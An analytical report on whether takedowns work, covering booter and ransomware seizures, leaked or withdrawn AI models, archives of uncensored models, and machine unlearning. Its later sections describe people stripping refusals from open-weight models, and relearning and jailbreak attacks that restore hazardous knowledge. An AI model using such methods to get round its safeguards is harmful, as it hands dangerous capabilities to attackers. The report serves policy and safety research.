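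A booter subscription costs from a few dollars to about $20 a month, and using one requires almost no skill. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Operators call their sites "stress-testing" services, but customers use them mainly for illegal purposes.

Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effects of the largest operation against this trade. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, which took about half of the working booters offline. A second wave on 5 May 2023 seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first wave. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, and they had been testing and ranking the sites every week.

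This gave the team unusually good data. The seized domains led to a warning page that the team hosted, which logged 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. The web-analytics company Similarweb supplied estimates of traffic to the domains before they were seized and to the sites that replaced them. The team also collected 1,704 forum posts and more than 34,000 messages from the booters' channels on Telegram, a messaging app.

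The researchers counted attacks using four independent sources. Two, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoy machines. Many booters use reflection, sending small requests to badly configured machines and forging the victim's address as the sender, so that much larger replies go to the victim. The decoys pose as such machines and record the intended victims. The third source was alerts from customers of the network company Netscout. The fourth was the running totals that booters display on their websites, which the researchers recorded from 207 sites every Monday.

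Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most used nearly the same name with a different ending. The samples are small, but the median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours to two, presumably because the operators were better prepared.

Few customers of the seized sites moved to the replacements. The seized sites had attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the first wave, while their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90%. The second wave cut traffic to the replacements by a further 70%. That traffic recovered within two weeks, but the next set of replacement sites attracted hardly anyone.

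The number of attacks fell by much less. The researchers modelled weekly attacks with a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot, and allowed for the underlying trend and the time of year. The model works with the logarithm of the expected count, so a coefficient *b* for the takedown multiplies the expected number of attacks by

e*ᵇ*

For Hopscotch *b* was −0.499, and e to the power of −0.499 is about 0.61, a fall of 39%. The same conversion gives the other percentages here:

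| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Modelled change | Modelled change at Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | Not significant |
| Netscout, attacks using the UDP protocol | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | Not significant |

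The team puts the fall at 20 to 40%. Reflection attacks exploit the UDP protocol. In Netscout's data, attacks using TCP, the other main protocol, showed no significant change, which is some evidence that the takedown affected booters in particular.

The last column shows that in two of the four sources, attacks fell by about as much the Christmas before, when police had seized nothing, so the takedown may not have caused all of the 2022 fall. The researchers reply that 2022 was the only year in which all four sources showed a significant fall, and that Netscout's count then reached its lowest level. They still treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

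The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no significant effect on attacks. In Hopscotch's data, the number of attacks eventually passed its earlier level, but without an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without the takedowns, this is poor evidence that they backfired.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary by the research team, attributes the recovery to a scattering of smaller services. The seized sites had lost most of their visitors. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived the two waves and stayed about the same size. The seizures badly damaged particular sellers but did not lastingly reduce demand.

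### Earlier action against booters

Collier and colleagues had studied the same market between 2014 and 2019. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced the arrest of three operators. Seven services went offline at once, and attacks stayed about a third below the expected level for at least ten weeks. The operation was smaller than the one in 2022, but its effect seems to have lasted longer.

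The 2018 action also closed two of the three large booters that had dominated the market. The market eventually recovered, and the third booter ended up with about 60% of it. This helped the surviving seller, but it may also have helped the police, since a market that depends on one supplier is easier to disrupt. The 2022 action did not concentrate the market in this way.

Closing a place where booters advertised worked at least as well as shutting down the booters themselves. In October 2016, Hack Forums removed its booter section after the site's owner spoke with an FBI agent. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018, and later attempts to revive it failed.

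The clearest sign of retaliation followed the seizure of a booter called Webstresser in April 2018. Attacks worldwide fell by 21% for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146% for four weeks. Collier and colleagues believe the additional attacks were reprisals. The comparison with other countries makes a fairly convincing case that the operation backfired locally, even though it reduced attacks overall.

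However, their method was better suited to finding successes than failures. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and then matched those periods to known events, so they would have missed takedowns that had no effect or increased the worldwide total.

### ALPHV and the hospitals

A seller can also respond to a takedown by becoming more dangerous. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, supplied ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The core group maintained the malware and the websites. Partners known as affiliates broke into organisations and kept most of each ransom. The group's rules banned attacks on some targets, including hospitals.

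In December 2023 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized several of ALPHV's websites and offered more than 500 victims a tool to recover their files. The group's administrator responded by lifting almost all restrictions on what affiliates could attack. They could now target hospitals and nuclear power stations, but still not Russia or other former Soviet states.

The main evidence for what followed is *#StopRansomware: ALPHV Blackcat*, a joint advisory that the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US health department updated in February 2024. It says ALPHV had leaked information on nearly 70 victims since mid-December 2023, with more in health care than in any other sector. The agencies say the number of health care victims was likely a response to the administrator's post encouraging affiliates to attack hospitals.

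There is strong evidence that the seizure caused the change in rules, because the administrator announced the change almost immediately and presented it as a response. It is plausible but less certain that the new rules led to more attacks on hospitals. The advisory gives no comparable figures from before the seizure, and ALPHV's affiliates had attacked health organisations under the old rules too. Leak sites also tend to omit victims who pay promptly, so a change in who paid could alter the ranking. The affiliates who stayed with a group that the FBI had infiltrated may simply have been the more reckless ones.

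It is even harder to judge whether the takedown did more harm than good overall. The FBI's tool spared some victims from paying, and the disruption may have prevented other attacks. But the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country, and the company's owner paid a ransom of about $22 million. That harm could outweigh a great deal of prevention, though the group's old rules might also have allowed an attack on a payments company. ALPHV is therefore good evidence that a takedown can lead a criminal group to abandon its restraint, but only suggestive evidence that this takedown did more harm than good.

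In March 2024 ALPHV posted a fake seizure notice and shut down, and an affiliate complained that the administrators had kept the whole Change Healthcare ransom.

### Attacking a seller's reputation

A criminal service needs its customers and partners to trust it, because they cannot go to court if it cheats them. Seizures alone leave that trust intact. Defenders of takedowns argue that police should damage it, because a seller can replace a server in a day but may need much longer to win back people who fear that the service is careless, dishonest or secretly under police control.

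In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and partners abroad took over the site where LockBit, then the most active ransomware service, published stolen data. They used the site to publish information about LockBit. Affiliates who logged in found a message from the police. The agency also revealed that LockBit had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted, which gave future victims a reason not to pay. In May, the agency named the man it believed to be the group's leader.

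The operation failed to keep LockBit offline. Vu and colleagues note that the group resurfaced after one week. The damage to its business seems to have lasted longer. In May 2024 the NCA reported that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and that average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. It also accused LockBit of padding its new site with old victims and other groups' attacks.

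These figures support the case for damaging reputations, but they come from the agency that ran the operation, and some of the missing affiliates may have joined rival groups. The operation combined exposure with seizures and arrests, so nobody can say how much the exposure contributed. LockBit was still operating in September 2025, when it released a fifth version of its ransomware.

Before the seizures of December 2022, the NCA had tried to undermine trust in booters by setting up fake ones that let people register and then showed them a warning. The fake sites received 7,001 visits over two months. At their peak on 30 December they drew about a third as many visits as the first-wave booters' old and new domains, but within about a week they were mostly inactive. The NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023 so that anyone who found a new booter would wonder who ran it.

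Vu and colleagues found some signs that this worked. Forum users warned one another about police traps and talked more about the risk of arrest than five years earlier. Two booter operators openly gave up, though they offered their domains and source code for sale, which could have put another seller in business. Distrust may also explain why so few people visited the sites that returned, but search engines had removed many booters from their results, and some customers may never have learned the new addresses. Attacks still recovered within six weeks, before the NCA revealed the scheme.

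There is better evidence for the effect of a cheaper NCA campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on the United States kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly discouraged new customers. Attacks on British targets began growing again within a few months of the campaign's end.

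## Withdrawn and leaked AI models, 2019 to 2026

Police could hurt booters and ransomware groups because they depended on servers, domain names and the trust of their customers. An AI model needs none of these once somebody has downloaded its weights. Every copy is identical to the original, no matter how many times it has been shared. Anyone with a copy can also alter the model, for instance by compressing it to run on a smaller computer.

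Unlike a worm, though, a model can't spread by itself. Somebody has to store its files and offer them to others, which can be a burden. The files for one large language model of late 2026 take up 765 gigabytes. Most people have no reason to keep files that size unless they think they might not be able to download them again.

Hosting sites can recognise a copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a different one. A site with a list of banned files' hashes can therefore block exact copies automatically, but it will miss altered copies.

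### DeepNude

DeepNude was an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. After the technology site Motherboard reported on it in June 2019, its makers closed their website and stopped all downloads and activations. According to NDTV, they said that they had "greatly underestimated" demand and that misuse was too likely if 500,000 people used the app.

DeepNude normally downloaded its trained model, 2.1 gigabytes in three files, from online storage after installation. That storage went offline, but The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reported that the copies on file-sharing networks already included the model. Hundreds of people were sharing cracked versions of the $50 edition, some containing malware. One chat server devoted to the app had more than 20,000 members. Programmers had also fixed bugs and removed the watermark that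 labeled the images as fake.

An open-source version of DeepNude soon appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, which deleted it on 9 July, according to Cisco's *DeepNude is back*. Copies kept spreading elsewhere, as Thalen reported in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*. The makers had predicted that some copies would circulate and said only that they didn't want to be the ones selling them. AFP (2019) quoted a campaign group wishing for a way to disable every version already in use.

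The unlabelled versions of DeepNude were more dangerous than the one its makers withdrew. But the withdrawal may not have caused them, because people often crack paid software that is still on sale, and the rush of interest began with the press coverage. If the makers had carried on, they would have kept supplying a working app to anyone who wanted it. Without a count of users before and after the withdrawal, the evidence shows only that it failed to remove DeepNude.

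### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the anonymous forum 4chan. BitTorrent lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

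One of these requests seems, on paper, to have removed hundreds of repositories. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, named a single GitHub repository called llama-dl. It also alleged that most of the repository's forks, which are copies under other users' accounts, infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

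But llama-dl was a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Deleting it 403 times made the model less convenient to obtain, but left the torrent and the files on people's computers in place. Earlier, a couple of hours after llama-dl went online, Meta had shut off the link the script relied on, and the script's author responded by copying all the files to another storage service.

That one mirror mattered little, because the torrent was already public. The notices can't have caused the leak, because it came before them. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, on far looser terms, which left most people with little reason to look for the leaked version. How well the notices would have worked over a longer period is therefore unknown.

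### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share models that generate images. Most are adapters, small add-on files that teach a general image model a particular style or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804, about 15%, imitated real people. Production was growing quickly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that users uploaded almost 2,400 new adapters labelled as celebrities in December 2024 alone, and that a single user had contributed 975.

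In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new laws, Civitai banned models of real people, deleting at least 50,000 models. Users had begun organising an archive earlier that month, when the site first indicated that its rules would have to change, and they worked faster during the short notice period that came with the ban.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that neither moderators nor visitors searching for a celebrity would notice them. They also built a separate website where entering a deleted model's name, old address or hash returned a link to the new copy. The reporter looked up models from a list of the deleted ones and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face.

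The condition for backfire given earlier, *i* > *rC*, leaves out copies that people make before a takedown because they expect it. Call the number of these *a*, and suppose that the takedown doesn't reach them. The threat and the takedown together then backfire when

*a* + *i* > *rC*

For Civitai, *rC* is at least 50,000, counting public listings, and *a* + *i* is a little over 5,000. The ban would have backfired by this measure only if archivists had re-uploaded about ten times as many models as the reporter found. The true number of re-uploads was probably higher than 5,000, since the reporter could find only models indexed on the archivists' website and people were still uploading more. The ban still seems to have removed far more public copies than it prompted people to upload, and the disguised names made the remaining copies harder for casual users to find.

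Later studies show that the copies lasted. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) catalogued, across eight sites, 23,947 image models advertised by their makers for uses the sites' rules prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. One archive listed 8,318 of them, including 997 that Civitai had already removed. The archive mainly provides links and relies on Hugging Face to store the files. The study traced 3,820 of these files to 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could probably disable a large part of the archive by acting against a few hundred users, until others replaced them.

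Wang and colleagues also report a sudden migration to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, which suggests a link. The word "migration" is misleading, though, because makers kept publishing models of this kind on Civitai, with 451 new ones in April and 446 in May. The archive may simply have imported a large batch of files that day. If so, the new rules led to extra copies without reducing the supply of new models on Civitai.

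Archives matter most to the people most determined to make fake nudes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied one such community on 4chan, whose members shared 98.7% of their sexual image models through a single archive. Of the models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available through other links. This figure can't be used to estimate how many deleted models survive overall, because an archive contains only models that someone saved.

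Posts on 4chan mentioning models and other tools also rose briefly in July and August 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) suggests that Civitai's ban may have pushed some sharing onto 4chan. The rise came two months after the ban, so the connection is plausible but weak.

### GPT-4o

Nobody outside OpenAI had the weights of GPT-4o, so its users could not archive it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm style complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026.

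Users who wanted to recreate GPT-4o elsewhere could not copy the model itself. They could only instruct another model to imitate its style or train one on conversations they had saved. Both methods produce a substitute, so this is a case of displacement, whereas a re-uploaded Civitai file is the original model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for six months in response to complaints, but it kept control of the model and could withdraw it again.

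### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

Developers usually train open-weight language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove those refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models that people had altered in this way and posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 versions of such models that others had compressed to run on ordinary computers. That is an average of 2.4 compressed versions per altered model, so deleting only the uncompressed models would leave most of the copies in place. Compression also changes a file's hash, so a list of banned hashes would miss these versions unless somebody had added each one.

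The average doesn't show how much this supply depends on a few accounts. More than a thousand accounts repackaged models, but three of them produced 52% of the compressed versions. One of the three, which had posted 936 compressed versions, later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, removing about 11% of the total at once. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account or why.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face acted much more narrowly, taking down a version of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 that did not refuse requests and that the version's maker had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. In Anthropic's tests in September, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

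Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same maker's other models stayed up. They included another version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting some conditions. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left others like it. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but doesn't clearly cover a model that merely refuses nothing.

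If the model was removed because of its advertised purpose, a maker can avoid removal by choosing a blander name, as the Civitai archivists did. Anyone who wanted the deleted model could find a very similar one on the same site, so the takedown can have done little to limit attackers. There is no sign that it led to more copies either.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, still sees a reason for hosts to act. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals on their own, but that this is different from offering everyone models with the refusals already removed.

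### Archives built before a removal

Some users of open-weight models have started preparing for possible removals. The Heretic Project, which makes software that strips refusals from models, deleted its altered versions of Meta's Llama models in May 2026 after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project later introduced a backup system, which AI-Radar's *Heretic Grimoire* links to the legal notices and critical press coverage.

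In an online discussion, the Heretic Project said it was "under attack". It rated access to its models as vulnerable because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face, with only a few copies on a Chinese site. Meta's notice achieved its immediate aim but probably encouraged the project to make its other models harder to remove. It is unclear how many extra copies have resulted.

Three other services try to keep models available through BitTorrent. Each torrent has a small description that lists the names and sizes of the files and the hashes of their pieces. A hash of this description, called the info hash, identifies the torrent. Seeders are people who have the files and upload them to others. A downloader usually finds seeders through a tracker, a server that records who is online for each info hash but doesn't store the files.

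- **Pirate Face** turns models from Hugging Face into public torrents. Each file comes with the hash that Hugging Face published for it, so that a downloader can check that nobody has tampered with it. While the original is still online, the torrent can also download from Hugging Face directly. If the original disappears, seeders are supposed to take over.
- **LibreAGI** is a private tracker, open only to people who apply or receive an invitation. Members earn credit by seeding, and they earn four times the basic rate for a model with only one remaining copy.
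- **llama.garden** publishes its list of torrents through Nostr, a network of independent servers that pass messages along, so the list doesn't depend on a single website.

LibreAGI has the most complete design for surviving its own closure. Its public catalogue contains the full description of every torrent, not just a link. Park (2026) explains in *LibreAGI* that if the site shut down, anyone with the catalogue could register the same descriptions with a new tracker. The info hashes would be unchanged, so people who still had the files could find one another again. Kimwolf's operators used a blockchain directory for the same purpose, to keep the closure of one site from breaking the connection.

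A surviving catalogue is useless, however, unless someone still has the files and keeps a computer online to share them. Users of llama.garden can report that a torrent has no seeders. To discourage false reports, the site first requires their computer to do about ten seconds of calculation.

Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links that "can never be taken down", and illustrates the idea with a deleted model that has 1,240 seeders. The same page has a live list of nine popular models. Eight had between one and nine sources, and the other had none listed. Three had only one source, including the 765-gigabyte model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If that source goes offline and Hugging Face has deleted the original, the link stops working.

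On 30 November 2026, LibreAGI's catalogue had only 33 entries, totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were models with their refusals removed. Park checked every entry against Hugging Face and found that the files matched. The 30 repositories they came from were all still online on 1 December, with no restrictions on downloading, so the archive had not yet preserved anything that was unavailable at its source. The number of members seeding the files is unknown because the public catalogue doesn't list it.

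Despite these figures, the archives might still work after a real removal. Few people have reason to seed a model while they can download it from Hugging Face in one step, and an announced ban might bring in many more seeders, as it did at Civitai. But at least one person would need to have saved a complete copy beforehand. Pirate Face accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, and its live list covers only those under one of two permissive types of licence. It would do little to protect a model that Hugging Face deleted within hours.

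The archives are good evidence that people copy models because they expect a takedown, but weak evidence that this has made models much more widespread. Most of the copies so far duplicate files that are easy to get anyway. Their effect would appear only after a removal, as a smaller *r* than the host expected.

### Whether removal still reduces use

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, but removal by sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Similarly, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would make fake pornography significantly harder to produce, at least temporarily.

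Figures on where people get models lend some support to this view. Pirate Face listed seven sources for Qwen3.8-27B, a popular language model, beside a counter of 7.3 million, apparently its downloads from Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because the sources were counted at one moment and the downloads over weeks. Still, it suggests that almost everyone uses the main host while they can, and some would probably not bother with a torrent.

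The figures for image models seem to suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that models listed by the big archive averaged 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 for those on Civitai. But archivists may have chosen models that were already popular, and the archive's counts may include downloads from the original sites. None of these figures track the same model before and after its removal, as a proper test would.

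Even when a host removes a model quickly, the copies people have already downloaded remain. In November 2026 a researcher found five models on Hugging Face that carried a hidden Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). One copy was still available on Ollama, a service that lets people download and run a model with a single command.

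The best counterfactual estimate in this area concerns websites that host fake pornography, not model files. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing such images without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites, closed after losing a service provider. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

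They used a method called synthetic control. For each site, they combined activity in other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the two events. They used this average to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without those events. On all three sites, actual activity stayed at or above the estimate, and the increases lasted.

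This is fairly strong evidence that the law and the closure together did not reduce activity on those sites, but weaker evidence that they backfired. The researchers did not subtract the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so the total could have fallen even as the other sites grew. On one of the three sites, the increase started before either event. Civitai's ban on models of real people also came in May 2025, which makes the causes harder to separate.

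The case for removing models from convenient hosts is stronger when the users are software developers. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used language models without refusals, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, which coincided with improvements to Ollama and was months before a new tool caused a surge in the supply of such models. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offered it by default. If developers choose whatever is easiest to install, dropping a model from Ollama's library could reduce its use considerably, even if every other copy stayed online.

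## Removing knowledge or behaviour from a model, 2020 to 2026

A host that removes a model takes away all of the model's abilities, harmless or not. A developer who still controls the model can be more selective by adjusting the weights so that the model no longer shows particular knowledge or behaviour. Researchers call this unlearning.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes why developers need to remove knowledge from models. European privacy law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, rights holders object to copied text, safety tests reveal hazardous knowledge, and models absorb misinformation. New requests arrive for as long as a model is in service, so the developer has to repeat the removal, and each round can damage the rest of the model a little more.

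Unlearned knowledge often rebounds after a little further training. Some deletions backfire, but there is far less evidence of that.

### Why developers don't simply retrain

The surest way to remove a record is to take it out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. If no other copy of the record remains in the data, the new weights can't contain it. Researchers therefore judge methods that avoid full retraining by how closely their results resemble a retrained model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) call a retrained model the ideal reference but say that producing one is prohibitively expensive, because it takes enormous computing power and a carefully curated dataset of billions of words.

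Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They divide the training data into *S* parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. Deleting one record then means retraining only one of the models. Scattered requests soon use up the saving, though. If *k* requests fall at random among *S* equal parts, the expected share of the models that need retraining is:

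1 − (1 − 1/*S*)*ᵏ*

With 20 parts and 50 requests, that is about 92%. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, which seriously handicaps a language model.

Most methods for language models are therefore approximate. They train the finished model a little more, with an objective designed to undo part of what it learned.

### Three unlearning objectives

The methods use two collections of text. The forget set *F* holds what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set *R* holds examples of what the model should keep. Let *θ* be the weights during unlearning, *θ*₀ the weights before it, and *p*(*x*; *θ*) the probability that a model with weights *θ* assigns to a text *x*. Each method adjusts *θ* to minimise *L*(*θ*).

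**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally raises the probability of the texts in the data, and this method lowers it for the forget set:

*L*(*θ*) = mean over *F* of log *p*(*x*; *θ*)

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the method keeps lowering the text's probability long after the model has stopped producing it. These further changes also damage other abilities that depend on the same weights. A variant called gradient difference subtracts *α* times the mean of log *p*(*x*; *θ*) over *R*, where the positive number *α* sets how strongly the method protects the retained material.

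**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** limits the push. Let *q*(*x*) be the ratio *p*(*x*; *θ*)/*p*(*x*; *θ*₀), which starts at 1 and falls as the text becomes less likely. The objective is:

*L*(*θ*) = (2/*β*) × mean over *F* of log(1 + *q*(*x*)ᵝ)

The positive number *β* controls how quickly the push fades. Differentiating with respect to log *p* gives its strength on each text:

2*q*ᵝ/(1 + *q*ᵝ)

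At the start this equals 1, as in gradient ascent. With *β* = 1, it drops to 0.18 when the text is ten times less likely than before. The loss can't fall below zero, so the model is less likely to collapse. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues object that the push never stops completely. Their method works on tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, and stops pushing on each one once the model is uncertain enough about it.

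**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Write *h*(*x*; *θ*) for the hidden state at one chosen layer, and let double bars stand for the length of such a list, treated as a vector. The objective is:

*L*(*θ*) = mean over *F* of ‖*h*(*x*; *θ*) − *cu*‖² + *α* × mean over *R* of ‖*h*(*x*; *θ*) − *h*(*x*; *θ*₀)‖²

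Here *u* is a random direction and *c* is a positive number that sets the distance along it. The first term moves the hidden states of forbidden text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers get little useful information from them. The second keeps the hidden states of other text where they were. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer has to choose *u* once and keep it, because with a new direction at every step the hidden states would stay roughly where they began.

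Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer attacks. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

### The relearning test

A low score on such questions has two possible explanations. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge and no longer use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly enough to separate the two. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If removal is complete, the final weights give no clue to the answer:

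*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

*Y* is the true answer, *θ* is now the weights after the original training, and *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers use relearning tests. In the simplest version, they briefly train the model on the removed facts and measure how fast the right answers return. A quick return is suspicious but hard to interpret, because the training itself supplies the answers.

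To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be guessed from one another and split them into two groups, *T* and *V*. They trained the model to unlearn both groups, retrained it on *T* alone and tested it on *V*. Since nothing in *T* reveals the answers in *V*, any *V* answers that return must already have been in the weights. Retraining on *T* only undoes the model's general tendency not to output this kind of fact.

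Their main experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in *T* and 157 in *V*. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and measured success as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, provided that unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one test on the dates of historical events, the "forgotten" dates were still recovered even though RMU had reduced accuracy on retained material to 25%.

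The rate overstates how much knowledge survives, because guessing contributes to it. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a recovery rate of about 31%. But 88% is far above what random guessing would produce.

Facts added later were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays in an extra round of training, then used unlearning methods to remove them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing would give. They suspect that facts added late are stored less deeply. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts make unlearning look more durable than it would be for the hazardous knowledge that developers most want to remove.

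Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model some birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them while changing only the second half, so the first half still held what it had learned. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

A model can still pass the test without having lost anything. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also suits facts better than skills, because it is hard to divide a skill like writing code into independent pieces and hold some back.

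### What came back in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same held-out design on the newer Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The last column shows results on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Method | Computer-attack questions after unlearning | The same questions after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
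|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 (no unlearning) | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

RMU's effect had almost completely disappeared. MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, did no better by itself. The last row shows the best result, where the model regained only 5.7 points and kept nearly all of its general knowledge.

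Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how hidden states vary from one text to another. Most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions, and unlearning mainly changes those. Relearning then restores them first. In their simplified model, the share of the change along a direction that relearning undoes in *t* steps is approximately:

1 − e^(−*aσ*²*t*)

Here *σ*² is the variation along that direction and *a* is a positive constant. If the attacker trains long enough to undo 90% of the change along a dominant direction, the same training undoes only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variation. The team's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant directions and targets the rest.

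MCU contributes less than this account suggests. Adding it to MLP Breaking alone lowered the relearned score by less than four points, while adding CIR, an existing technique that removes the dominant directions from each training step, lowered it by almost nineteen. CIR rests on a similar idea, so the explanation may well be right even though MCU helps mainly as a supplement.

The result of a relearning test also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for effective settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the mixture of texts. At the lowest rate, retraining recovered almost nothing. The strongest attack trained on forgotten and retained material together, and recovered more than training on either alone. After trying enough settings, Deeb and Roger also overcame a defence designed to make retraining difficult.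 A developer who tests only one setting could easily conclude that a weak method is secure.

Some methods slow an attacker down. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model treated with its method took 820 training steps to regain 90% of its original performance, compared with 290 for a version of NPO. That is nearly three times as many, but the attack used no more than 50 examples, so 820 steps is still little work. Jailbreak prompts recovered 38.4% without retraining.

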